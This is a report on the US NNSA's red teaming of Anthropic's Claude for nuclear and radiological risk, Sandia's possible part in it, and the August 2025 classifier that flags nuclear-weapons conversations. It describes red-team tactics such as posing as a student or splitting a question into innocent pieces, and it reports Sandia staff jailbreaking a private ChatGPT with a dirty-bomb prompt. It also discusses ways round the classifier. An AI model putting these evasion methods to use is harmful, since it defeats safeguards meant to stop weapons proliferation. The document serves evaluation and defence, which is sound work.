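# Sandia National Laboratories and the NNSA's testing of frontier AI for nuclear risk

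## How the NNSA came to test Claude, 2023 to early 2025

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the United States' nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's commercial AI model, Claude, could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The pilot was planned to end in February 2025, but the NNSA and Anthropic kept working together after that. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude about nuclear weapons as concerning or benign.

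Sandia National Laboratories is one of the NNSA's three weapons laboratories, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has publicly said whether or how Sandia took part in this work. In its August 2025 account, Anthropic thanked "NNSA and DOE national laboratories" (DOE is the Department of Energy) without naming any of them. It also linked the laboratories more clearly to building the classifier than to testing Claude, which it said "NNSA staff" had done. Contractors run the laboratories, so Sandia employees are not strictly NNSA staff, though Anthropic may not have used the term that precisely.

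### The NNSA and its laboratories

The NNSA is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy. It is best known for maintaining the nuclear stockpile, the job that Salem (2025) highlights in the trade newsletter article *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*. It also works to stop other states and groups from getting nuclear weapons. The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, adds that the agency monitors threats and coordinates emergency responses. The AI tests seem to belong to this protective side of the agency, since Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for the NNSA when the tests became public, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation.

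Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three weapons laboratories among the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive part of a warhead. Sandia, whose main site is in Albuquerque, engineers most of the rest, such as the arming and firing systems, and makes the parts work together. Nobody has said how the laboratories divided the work with Anthropic. Based on their weapons roles, one might guess that questions about bomb physics would go to Los Alamos or Livermore before Sandia, but all three also work on nonproliferation.

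### Red teaming, and answers that a company may not hold

The NNSA's method was red teaming, in which experts try to make a system do what it should not. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines it as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. In a nuclear exercise, a specialist poses as someone who wants a weapon. She might ask for help outright, present the question as coursework, or split it into several innocent-looking pieces. She then judges whether the answers would have helped a real weapon-builder.

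A company testing its own model for nuclear risk has trouble judging the model's answers. Much of what the US government knows about nuclear weapons is "restricted data", a legal category under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that covers the design and manufacture of weapons and the production of the nuclear material inside them. Only people with the right clearance and a need for the information may see it, so Anthropic's ordinary staff cannot lawfully hold the answers they would need to check Claude's output.

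An engineer without clearance cannot tell whether Claude's confident answer to a question about weapon design is correct or subtly wrong. The difference matters because a wrong answer could hinder a weapon-builder. The engineer may not know which questions to ask either, because the government keeps the difficult steps in making a weapon secret. A cleared expert cannot simply tell the engineer which parts of an answer are correct, because doing so could itself confirm classified information. Anthropic wrote that the sensitivity of the subject makes such evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone".

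The solution is to give people with clearance access to the model on a computer system that the government has approved for secret material. However, the detailed results tend to remain secret too.

Secrecy may also limit what a model can learn. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads a Sandia project to train an AI model across the three weapons laboratories, told insideHPC in *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025) that commercial language models often fall short on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission because the specialized data is held inside the laboratories. This is some evidence that commercial models have not absorbed that data, but weaker evidence that they are safe. Rajamanickam was talking about tools for weapons scientists, whose questions are likely to be much more demanding than a beginner's, and a model could still help a beginner by pulling together what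 is already in the open literature.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under section 4.1(b), the Secretary of Energy had 270 days, until late July 2024, to develop a plan for AI model evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for controlled trials) and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether AI could generate outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities. The Secretary was also required to develop guardrails against the same risks and, where appropriate, to consult private AI laboratories.

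The order separately required developers to report the results of their own red teaming on the largest models. Until federal guidance on such tests came out, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Nuclear weapons were not on that interim list, which fits the idea that nuclear risk was for the government to test, although the order contains no explanation for the omission.

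The Energy Department gave the NNSA the work under Section 4.1(b), though the section does not mention the agency. On 7 May 2024, Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), a report on a new departmental AI programme, mentioned that the department, through the NNSA, had been "evaluating and red-teaming models" as part of the executive order. The article named no company, but it looks like an early public sign of the tests on Claude, which had started the month before.

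On 24 October 2024, Biden followed the order with a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. This time the White House named the NNSA and set the Energy Department three deadlines. The deadline dates below are counted from the day of signing.

| Deadline | Date | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risk |
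| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it |
| 270 days | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Send the President the findings, a recommendation on corrective action and a statement on whether the test methods were adequate |

The capability was to include infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data and classified threat information. It was also to include automated evaluations, an interface for human red teamers, and the technical and legal means to bring models, including companies' proprietary ones, into the facilities quickly. Testers were to test each model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing a modified model gives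 a better idea of what a determined adversary could get out of it.

The memorandum also put the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, in charge of voluntary pre-release tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and gave nuclear and radiological risk to the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the NNSA's task as leading the nuclear and radiological tests "on behalf of the U.S. government". The NNSA was to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. A month after the memorandum, the institute became chair of an interagency testing group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

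The nuclear clause did not require companies to hand over their models, so the 30-day period would begin only once a developer had chosen to cooperate. It also did not call for publication, so even if the Energy Department had met every deadline, the findings could have gone only to the President and the institute.

All three deadlines fell after Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, 20 January 2025, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). A further order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever got in the way of American AI dominance. The order behind the NNSA's tests was gone, but neither of Trump's orders stopped the tests outright.

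NSM-25 lasted longer. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, but this one stayed formally in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Energy Department was therefore still formally required to carry out the three tasks when they came due. Whether it completed them is not public, though there is a sign that it struggled with the first. The Technology Modernization Fund's case for a $28.4 million investment that began in December 2025 lists "limited AI development infrastructure" at the NNSA that "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The NNSA should have been working towards rapid evaluation by February 2025. The investment also has to cover wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing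 radiological accidents, so only part of it is for AI testing.

The public text of the 2026 replacement contains no duty to test models for nuclear risk. The closest provision is for partnerships between several agencies, including the Energy Department, and "willing private-sector companies". These may include joint red-team exercises, but their stated purpose is to help secure the companies' technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the change was made because NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. It does not mention testing models for nuclear risk. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain such a duty without the public knowing.

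### The pilot

The tests on Claude began before Biden signed NSM-25 and became public three weeks after he signed it. Anthropic gave the story to Axios, whose article *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* remains the main source for this period.

According to the article, the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, looking for ways in which people could misuse it, for instance to develop weapons. Anthropic brought out a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June, and the pilot moved on to that one. It was to run through February 2025. (Axios first reported that the pilot had been extended to February and then corrected this, so the date was the end of the programme as it stood and not a sign of extra time.)

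Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It had drawn on an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Amazon made a deal with the US intelligence agencies in 2013, spent the following years building secure computing for them, and won contracts to house classified and top-secret data. The NNSA's testers probably used Claude on Amazon's classified cloud, but Axios did not report where the model ran.

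The belief that nobody had put a model in a top-secret environment before this test is Anthropic's own, and Scientific American gives a different milestone. In late 2024 Anthropic offered Claude on a platform run by the data company Palantir and cleared up to the "secret" level, which by public accounts made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. A top-secret test that began in April would have come earlier and at a higher level of classification. The two accounts can both be right if "operating" means daily use by officials and excludes trials. However, Axios does not give the date on which Claude entered the top-secret environment.

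Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said that industry led in building frontier models while the federal government had "unique expertise" for judging certain national security risks. Smith called the NNSA "uniquely situated" for this type of evaluation and said there was a national security imperative to test AI's "ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". Her wording is close to that of section 4.1(b) of the 2023 order. Together with the Axios line of May 2024, it suggests that the NNSA saw the pilot as part of its work under that order, though neither she nor Anthropic said so in the article.

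### What the tests found

Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. It disclosed which two models the NNSA tested and what the agency was looking for. It did not disclose the number of testers, any of their questions, the scoring method or, most importantly, whether Claude ever produced something that a weapon-builder could use.

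Later statements give little indication of what the NNSA found. In early 2025, Anthropic wrote in a post about its in-house red team that its models fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them to substantially raise national security risks. This was the company's judgement about several kinds of danger together, not an NNSA finding. The decision to build a classifier is also ambiguous. The NNSA's testers may have got worrying answers, or Anthropic and the NNSA may only have wanted a safeguard ready before a stronger model gave some.

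When the pilot became public, Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one lasted at least into the summer of 2025. That August, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partnership had run for more than a year. It described the aim as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret settings, whereas Anthropic described an ongoing assessment of proliferation risk. Anthropic also wrote that the two sides had begun to develop safeguards after "a year" of red teaming by NNSA staff. If that year began in April 2024, work on the safeguards started around April 2025, about two months after the pilot was due to finish.

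## Where Sandia appears in the public record

Axios did not name a laboratory when it reported the 2024 pilot, and Anthropic later credited only "DOE national laboratories", so any evidence that Sandia took part has to come from other documents. The NNSA's evaluation of Sandia for the year to September 2024 comes closer than any other public document to describing the lab as a tester of frontier models. The agency credited Sandia with work on large language models for its counterterrorism and counterproliferation mission, and with helping government agencies manage the risks of AI, but it named no AI company or model in that passage.

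Public documents on Sandia and AI fall into three kinds. In a very few, the government credits Sandia with assessing AI's risks. In others, Sandia is, or may be, part of a group with that job, and nothing shows which member did what. The rest describe Sandia using or building AI, which is little evidence of whether it tested anyone's model for danger.

### A chatbot and a hearing, mid-2024

In May 2024, a month after the NNSA began testing Claude, Sandia gave its employees SandiaAI Chat, a private copy of ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud. According to Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat*, no other site in the nuclear weapons complex had offered its staff such a tool. Employees can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees what they type. More than 10,000 people had tried it by the time the article appeared.

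Sandia's cybersecurity team also tried to get past the model's safeguards. Brian Sims, the project's technical lead, said the idea of "jailbreaking" the model had intrigued the team, for example by getting it to explain how to build a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The team found a few ways around the security features and reported them to Microsoft.

In this case, Sandia staff red-teamed a commercial model, with a radiological weapon as the example, so it deserves some weight. But they were checking the security of a tool for Sandia's own use and needed to know whether the filters worked. The purpose of the NNSA's tests was to judge the model's answers to such questions. Sims did not say whether anyone got an answer to the dirty bomb question, or whether a weapons specialist looked at one.

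On 4 June 2024 Jen Gaudioso, the director of Sandia's computing research centre, testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Gaudioso, 2024), she used Sandia as an example of the national laboratories' role in computing. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), she argued that the Energy Department's data and supercomputers put the laboratories in a good position to shape AI. In this account, Sandia builds AI and supplies data for it. A brief search found no testimony in which an official describes Sandia testing frontier models, though a longer search might find some.

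### The TRAINS Taskforce, November 2024

On 20 November 2024, six days after the Axios article, the AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, and the Department of Energy each published a version of the announcement, both titled *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In NIST's version, the members include the Energy Department and "ten of its National Laboratories", without names. The Energy Department's version (2024) lists the ten: Argonne, Pacific Northwest, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia, Oak Ridge, Brookhaven, Savannah River, Lawrence Berkeley, Idaho and Los Alamos.

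Sandia is therefore one of the ten, as are the other two weapons laboratories. Members were to develop new ways of evaluating AI models and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The institute listed radiological and nuclear security as the first subject, ahead of chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

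The government clearly meant Sandia to help test AI models, but it did not say which of the taskforce's subjects Sandia would cover, and no published result from the taskforce carries Sandia's name. Membership may be only loosely related to nuclear work. Another member, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, named two representatives when it announced that it had joined (PNNL, 2024). Jessica Baweja is an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Neither job suggests a specialist in bomb design. Sandia does not seem to have published a similar notice, so its representatives' names and fields are unknown.

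The NNSA had already been testing Claude for seven months when the taskforce was formed, so the tests did not originate with it. In an update to its page, NIST said the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies as of May 2026.

### The NNSA's evaluation of December 2024

The NNSA grades Sandia's contractor, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, every year and bases part of its fee on the grade. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report*, dated 13 December 2024, covers October 2023 to September 2024, which includes the first six months of the tests on Claude.

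Under an objective on counterterrorism and emergency response, the agency praised Sandia's tools for disabling nuclear devices, its realistic training devices and its "advancement of AI and Large Language Model capabilities". It said this expertise had been "instrumental" in helping the weapons complex and the wider government "manage AI-related risks" and find secure ways to use the technology in their work.

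The dates and the part of the agency both fit the Claude pilot, since Sandia did this work for the mission overseen by Wendin Smith, the official who spoke about the pilot. If Sandia specialists had spent the summer of 2024 red teaming Claude, an unclassified evaluation might well have described it in similar words.

The evaluation's wording would also fit a laboratory that had built language models for emergency responders and advised agencies on using chatbots without leaking secrets. Its mention of secure ways to adopt AI suggests that kind of work. The NNSA also writes these evaluations to justify a fee, so they tend to be generous and give little detail. It seems very likely that Sandia did something on AI risk for the NNSA that year, but much less certain that this included testing a commercial model.

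Later in the evaluation, the NNSA credited Sandia with helping the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop language for Executive Order 14110, the order behind the NNSA's own tests. Given CISA's job, Sandia's contribution probably concerned cybersecurity or critical infrastructure rather than the nuclear clause. Sandia also gave CISA a strategy for using more AI applications with suitable security measures.

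The NNSA also mentioned a set of AI assessment reports from Sandia, without giving their titles. They had more subscribers that year than any other reports in their field. Senior officials had praised them for helping agencies adopt AI and use it securely, so they probably didn't cover what someone could learn from a model about building a bomb.

Sandia's unclassified technical reports usually reach the public through OSTI, the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A brief search there turned up no Sandia report on testing a frontier model for nuclear risk. This is weak evidence that Sandia did no such tests, because a useful report on them would probably contain classified material.

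### OpenAI's agreement, January 2025

At the end of January 2025 OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists associated with the national laboratories would get access to its latest models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, the company said researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would use them. It planned to install its o1 model, or another from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The planned uses included protecting the power grid, treating disease and studying basic physics. OpenAI also promised to support work on "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide".

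This announcement mentions Sandia, a frontier model, nuclear weapons and a safety review together. OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review the laboratories' proposed uses of the model in nuclear work and consult with them on AI safety, whereas in the NNSA's pilot the government had tested a company's model.

Engadget reported no plan for the laboratories to test whether o1 could help someone build a weapon, so on this evidence Sandia was a customer rather than an evaluator. A Sandia physicist who used the model every day might still have noticed if it gave out weapons information that it shouldn't, and could perhaps have raised this in the consultations.

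### The office that leads on AI

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) gave the NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme the lead in working out how AI, "and large language models in particular", changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction. The subprogramme studies how improvised, stolen or otherwise unfamiliar nuclear devices would work and how to defeat them. Part of its funding was to maintain a repeatable framework for assessing how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability. The department also wanted to train and keep nuclear experts who could evaluate frontier models promptly and at the right level of classification. It named no laboratory in describing this work.

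The subprogramme has kept the lead since. Its budget was $148.0 million in fiscal 2025 and stayed there in 2026, although the Department of Energy had asked for $190.5 million. In its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department asked for $200.1 million for 2027. Most of this is probably not for AI, since the subprogramme also runs experiments on nuclear materials and threat devices. However, the department wanted some of the increase for studying how AI tools combined with open-source codes could help an adversary. It also planned to invest in the five national laboratories, again unnamed, that support the subprogramme's work on materials, computer codes and experiments.

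Sandia is almost certainly one of the five. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Sandia, which covers October 2024 to September 2025, praised the lab's "stellar support" for the Office of Nuclear Threat Science, which leads on AI. The NNSA listed that support as speeding up validation programmes, giving operational guidance to the Defense Department's partners and assessing the risks of nuclear materials. The unredacted text of the whole section on global nuclear security does not mention AI.

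By contrast, the NNSA wrote in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Livermore, which covers the same twelve months, that Livermore experts "helped shape a methodology that has transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks". The watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs quotes the passage in its analysis, *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*. The methodology sounds much like the framework in the budget requests, though the NNSA has not publicly connected the two.

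The difference is some evidence that Sandia did not have a leading role in 2025, the year of the classifier. If Sandia had built much of the classifier, its evaluation would probably include at least a vague line of praise like Livermore's. But the NNSA redacted parts of Sandia's evaluation, including some of the paragraph just before the praise for its Nuclear Threat Science work, so the public copy could be missing such a line.

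The NNSA's evaluation of Livermore in 2025 contains a sentence close to one in its evaluation of Sandia a year earlier. Both cover AI-related risks and ways for the wider government to adopt language models. The NNSA may have been describing one effort that the laboratories shared, with Livermore more prominent by the second year. This is a guess from the wording, but if it is right, Sandia contributed to the risk work even without a mention in 2025.

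The Energy Department's figures by site are also consistent with a shared effort. For fiscal 2027, it requested $98.1 million for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at Sandia, $115.5 million at Los Alamos and $127.4 million at Livermore. Together, the three laboratories would get a little over half of the national total. The money would also pay for emergency teams, forensics and equipment, and the department did not say how much of any laboratory's share was for AI.

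### Models and projects of Sandia's own

In December 2025 Sandia announced a prototype AI model that the three weapons laboratories had trained together under Sandia's lead. insideHPC reports that the model is called Chandler, after an Arizona city roughly midway between the laboratories. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own data. Software then averages the copies' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and sends the result back for another round, so each laboratory's data stays on site.

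Siva Rajamanickam said that commercial models often answer the NNSA's questions poorly, which might suggest that somebody at Sandia had tried them on weapons-related questions. If so, they were looking for a useful tool. Rajamanickam gave no scores and named no commercial product.

The last item is a meeting on AI for nuclear deterrence that Sandia held on 17 and 18 March, probably in 2026. *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*, an article in the laboratory's newspaper, Sandia Lab News, says Sandia currently has "about nine AI projects for nuclear security, all funded by NNSA". It does not list them, so one could involve testing frontier models. That is unlikely, because the meeting was meant to get Sandia's weapons staff to use more AI, and the speakers talked about quicker report writing and faster production.

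| Document | Date | Sandia's place in it | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandia Lab News on SandiaAI Chat | Launch in May 2024 | Runs a private ChatGPT; its security team got round some safeguards | User |
| Gaudioso, testimony | 4 June 2024 | An example of the laboratories' role in computing | Builder |
| Department of Energy on TRAINS | 20 November 2024 | One of ten member laboratories | Part of a group |
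| NNSA, evaluation for fiscal 2024 | 13 December 2024 | Worked on language models and helped agencies manage AI risks | Assessing AI risk, with no model named |
| Engadget on OpenAI's agreement | January 2025 | Its researchers get OpenAI's models | User |
| Anthropic on the classifier | August 2025 | Not named; credit goes to "DOE national laboratories" | Perhaps part of a group |
| NNSA, evaluation for fiscal 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Supports the office that leads on AI, in other work | Perhaps part of a group |
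| insideHPC on Chandler | December 2025 | Leads the three-laboratory model | Builder |
| Sandia Lab News on the deterrence meeting | March, probably 2026 | Has about nine AI projects with NNSA money | User and builder |
| Department of Energy, fiscal 2027 request | 2026 | Probably one of five unnamed laboratories | Perhaps part of a group |

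## The nuclear classifier of August 2025 and the objections to it

The classifier that Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025 let the company use some of what the NNSA had learned from testing Claude without seeing the secret findings. Anthropic's staff can run the classifier without having to judge whether Claude's answers are technically correct.

### How the NNSA and Anthropic built it

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish talk about developing weapons from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list drew on the agency's tests, but the NNSA wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. Anthropic has sensibly not published the list, since anyone who had it could phrase questions to avoid the indicators.

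Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into software that labels conversations in real time. The company compared it to an email spam filter. It gives each conversation a score, and presumably a cut-off decides which scores count as concerning. Lowering the cut-off would catch more people trying to build weapons, but it would also flag more students.

Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts whose correct labels they already knew. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300. Real conversations would have been best, but the NNSA could not share its classified material, and Anthropic would have had to give its customers' chats to a nuclear weapons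 agency. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that they used synthetic prompts for privacy reasons.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle. This procedure tests whether the classifier applies the NNSA's list correctly, but not whether the list covers the right things, for which Anthropic had to take the agency's word.

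In its step-by-step account, Anthropic attributes all of the government's work to the NNSA. Specialists from Sandia or another laboratory may have drafted indicators or checked labels, but Anthropic does not say that they did.

### What the test results imply

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These are the company's own figures from what it called preliminary testing. Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected the story because the classifier had instead labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

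Anthropic's text gives only percentages, but they imply approximate counts. Since the classifier flagged no benign prompts, all its errors were misses. These were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). If the total was a little over 300, there must have been 12 misses, since 11 would mean at most 293 prompts and 13 would mean at least 338. Twelve misses would mean roughly 230 concerning prompts and about 85 benign ones.

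The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the test's mix of concerning and harmless prompts. A classifier that labeled every prompt concerning would have scored 73% on the same test. In real traffic, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would score almost 100%.

The absence of false positives is encouraging, but 85 prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign conversations would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the test is therefore compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 3.5%. The test is too small to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

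Even a low false-positive rate would matter because concerning conversations are so rare. Anthropic has not said how rare they are, but if 1 in 1,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, 100,000 would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on the true false-positive rate.

| True false-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
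| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | About 3,500 | 2.6% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 49% |

The test results are compatible with every row. The top row is close to the worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. The share of correct flags also depends on how rare concerning conversations are assumed to be. If 1 conversation in 100 were concerning, about a fifth of the flags would be correct even at the 3.5% rate. A low share would be tolerable if a flag only led to a closer look, but it would be a serious problem if Anthropic automatically cut off the people flagged.

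The detection rate is also uncertain, since 12 misses in about 230 prompts are consistent with a true rate of roughly 91% to 97%. That range assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Someone who splits a question into innocent-looking pieces would probably be harder to catch. But a person working on a weapon would have to ask many questions, and the classifier would have another chance to flag them each time.

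It is also unclear how independent the test was. Axios reported that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic's account mentions them only for testing, but it describes several rounds of testing and adjustment. If the final figures come from prompts that had already guided the adjustments, the figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic did not say whether it kept a fresh set of prompts for the final test.

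### What happened in use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. This partial coverage limits the protection more than the classifier's misses do. If the classifier ran on 10% of traffic, for example, it would catch fewer than 10% of concerning conversations.

Reports differed on what the classifier does when it finds a concerning conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said it could "block" such conversations, and gave building nuclear reactors as an example of a concerning subject. Anthropic wrote of monitoring and flagging, and the classifier is not supposed to flag discussions of reactors.

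In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. These events were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Anthropic caught the false positives with what it calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about enriched uranium may look suspicious on its own, but if many people ask similar questions in the week of an air strike, they are probably following the news.

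This second step should work well when many false flags have a common cause. It would probably help less with a single graduate student whose unusual thesis topic resembles weapons work. Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier wrongly flagged or how many flags its reviewers upheld, so its statement that the classifier performed well in real use is hard to check.

Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real misuse comes from its own staff. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is a useful check because the testers could not have tailored their prompts to the new tool. But Anthropic did not say how many prompts there were or whether any got through, and deliberately concerning prompts may be easier to spot than those of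 someone trying to hide their intent. It also gave no example of the classifier catching a member of the public who was seeking a weapon. There may have been no such cases, or the company may have had good reason not to discuss them.

### The objections in WIRED

Two months after the announcement, WIRED published Matthew Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), which includes doubts about the classifier from outside experts Heidy Khlaaf and Oliver Stephenson.

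Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's extract from the article, she sees Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. The NNSA's tests would also prove little, since a model that never learned the secrets would not reveal them whatever the testers asked.

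She is probably right about the training data, given what the head of Sandia's AI project said about commercial models. But a model might derive secret information without being trained on secret documents. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

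A model might combine the pieces in a similar way, and the NNSA's cleared testers could tell whether it had done so correctly. Khlaaf's argument therefore seems too strong if she means that such tests can show nothing. It is still a fair warning against concluding much from a clean result on a particular set of questions. The NNSA's results are secret, so outsiders don't know whether they were clean.

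Phillips's case also raises a difficulty for Anthropic, because if a student could produce a design from public sources in 1976, it is not obvious how much a chatbot adds. Building a bomb also takes much more than a design. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most capable models, discussed AI with nuclear security experts in 2025 at workshops it ran with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update* (2026) reported that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. It suggested that strengthening the security of nuclear sites might deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models.

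The workshops dealt with theft from civilian facilities and sabotage, and left out weapons design because so much of it is classified. Their conclusion applies less to a government that already has the material but lacks the expertise. But it suggests that terrorists might find it more useful to ask an AI how a site protects its plutonium than how to design a weapon. The experts worried that AI could piece together a facility's layout from scattered public data, plan an attack or help deceive the staff. Anthropic described its classifier as detecting weapons development, and has not said whether it would also detect conversations about theft or sabotage.

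Khlaaf also objects that work of this kind gives AI companies access to sensitive nuclear data, which their models could then reveal. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that a model trained on such data would retain some of it, that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model's answers, and that people have always found ways around the safeguards. It also argues that AI companies lack the expertise to recognize nuclear secrets or manage their misuse.

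Their examples are AI tools for licensing nuclear reactors, which need project data from the operators, and OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories. The classifier is a weaker example. Anthropic received a list that the NNSA had written for sharing, and the NNSA did its red teaming in a secure environment. On this account, no secrets had to reach Anthropic's ordinary staff. The objection may still apply to the test transcripts, which would show what the testers asked and what Claude answered. Anthropic has not said who keeps them or whether they could become training data.

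The claim that people can get round any safeguard applies to the classifier too. Guerra and Khlaaf cite research showing that some attacks work across many models, which is a good reason not to rely on any single defence. But finding a way round a safeguard may take time and skill, and the classifier might flag each failed attempt. It could still be useful against beginners even if a well-prepared intelligence service could avoid it.

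Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic. He thought the concerns were worth taking seriously but wanted Anthropic to explain what risk it was worried about. He cautioned that classification means putting a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into such a tool.

The complaint about the risk is hard to answer from what Anthropic has published. The company wrote of "dangerous technical knowledge" and bad actors without saying whether it meant a government, a terrorist group or a lone physicist, or which part of making a weapon Claude might speed up. Readers cannot judge whether missing 1 concerning conversation in 20 is acceptable without those details, because that rate might be fine against someone who needs months of help but dangerous against someone who needs a single answer.

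Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because publishing the indicators would defeat their purpose. But Anthropic could publish the share of traffic it monitors, the number of flags and the proportion that were correct without revealing anything about nuclear weapons. OpenAI has been a little more open about testing. In its safety report on the o1 model, it disclosed that nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics had tested a version without the usual refusals. Anthropic has not said how many testers the NNSA used.

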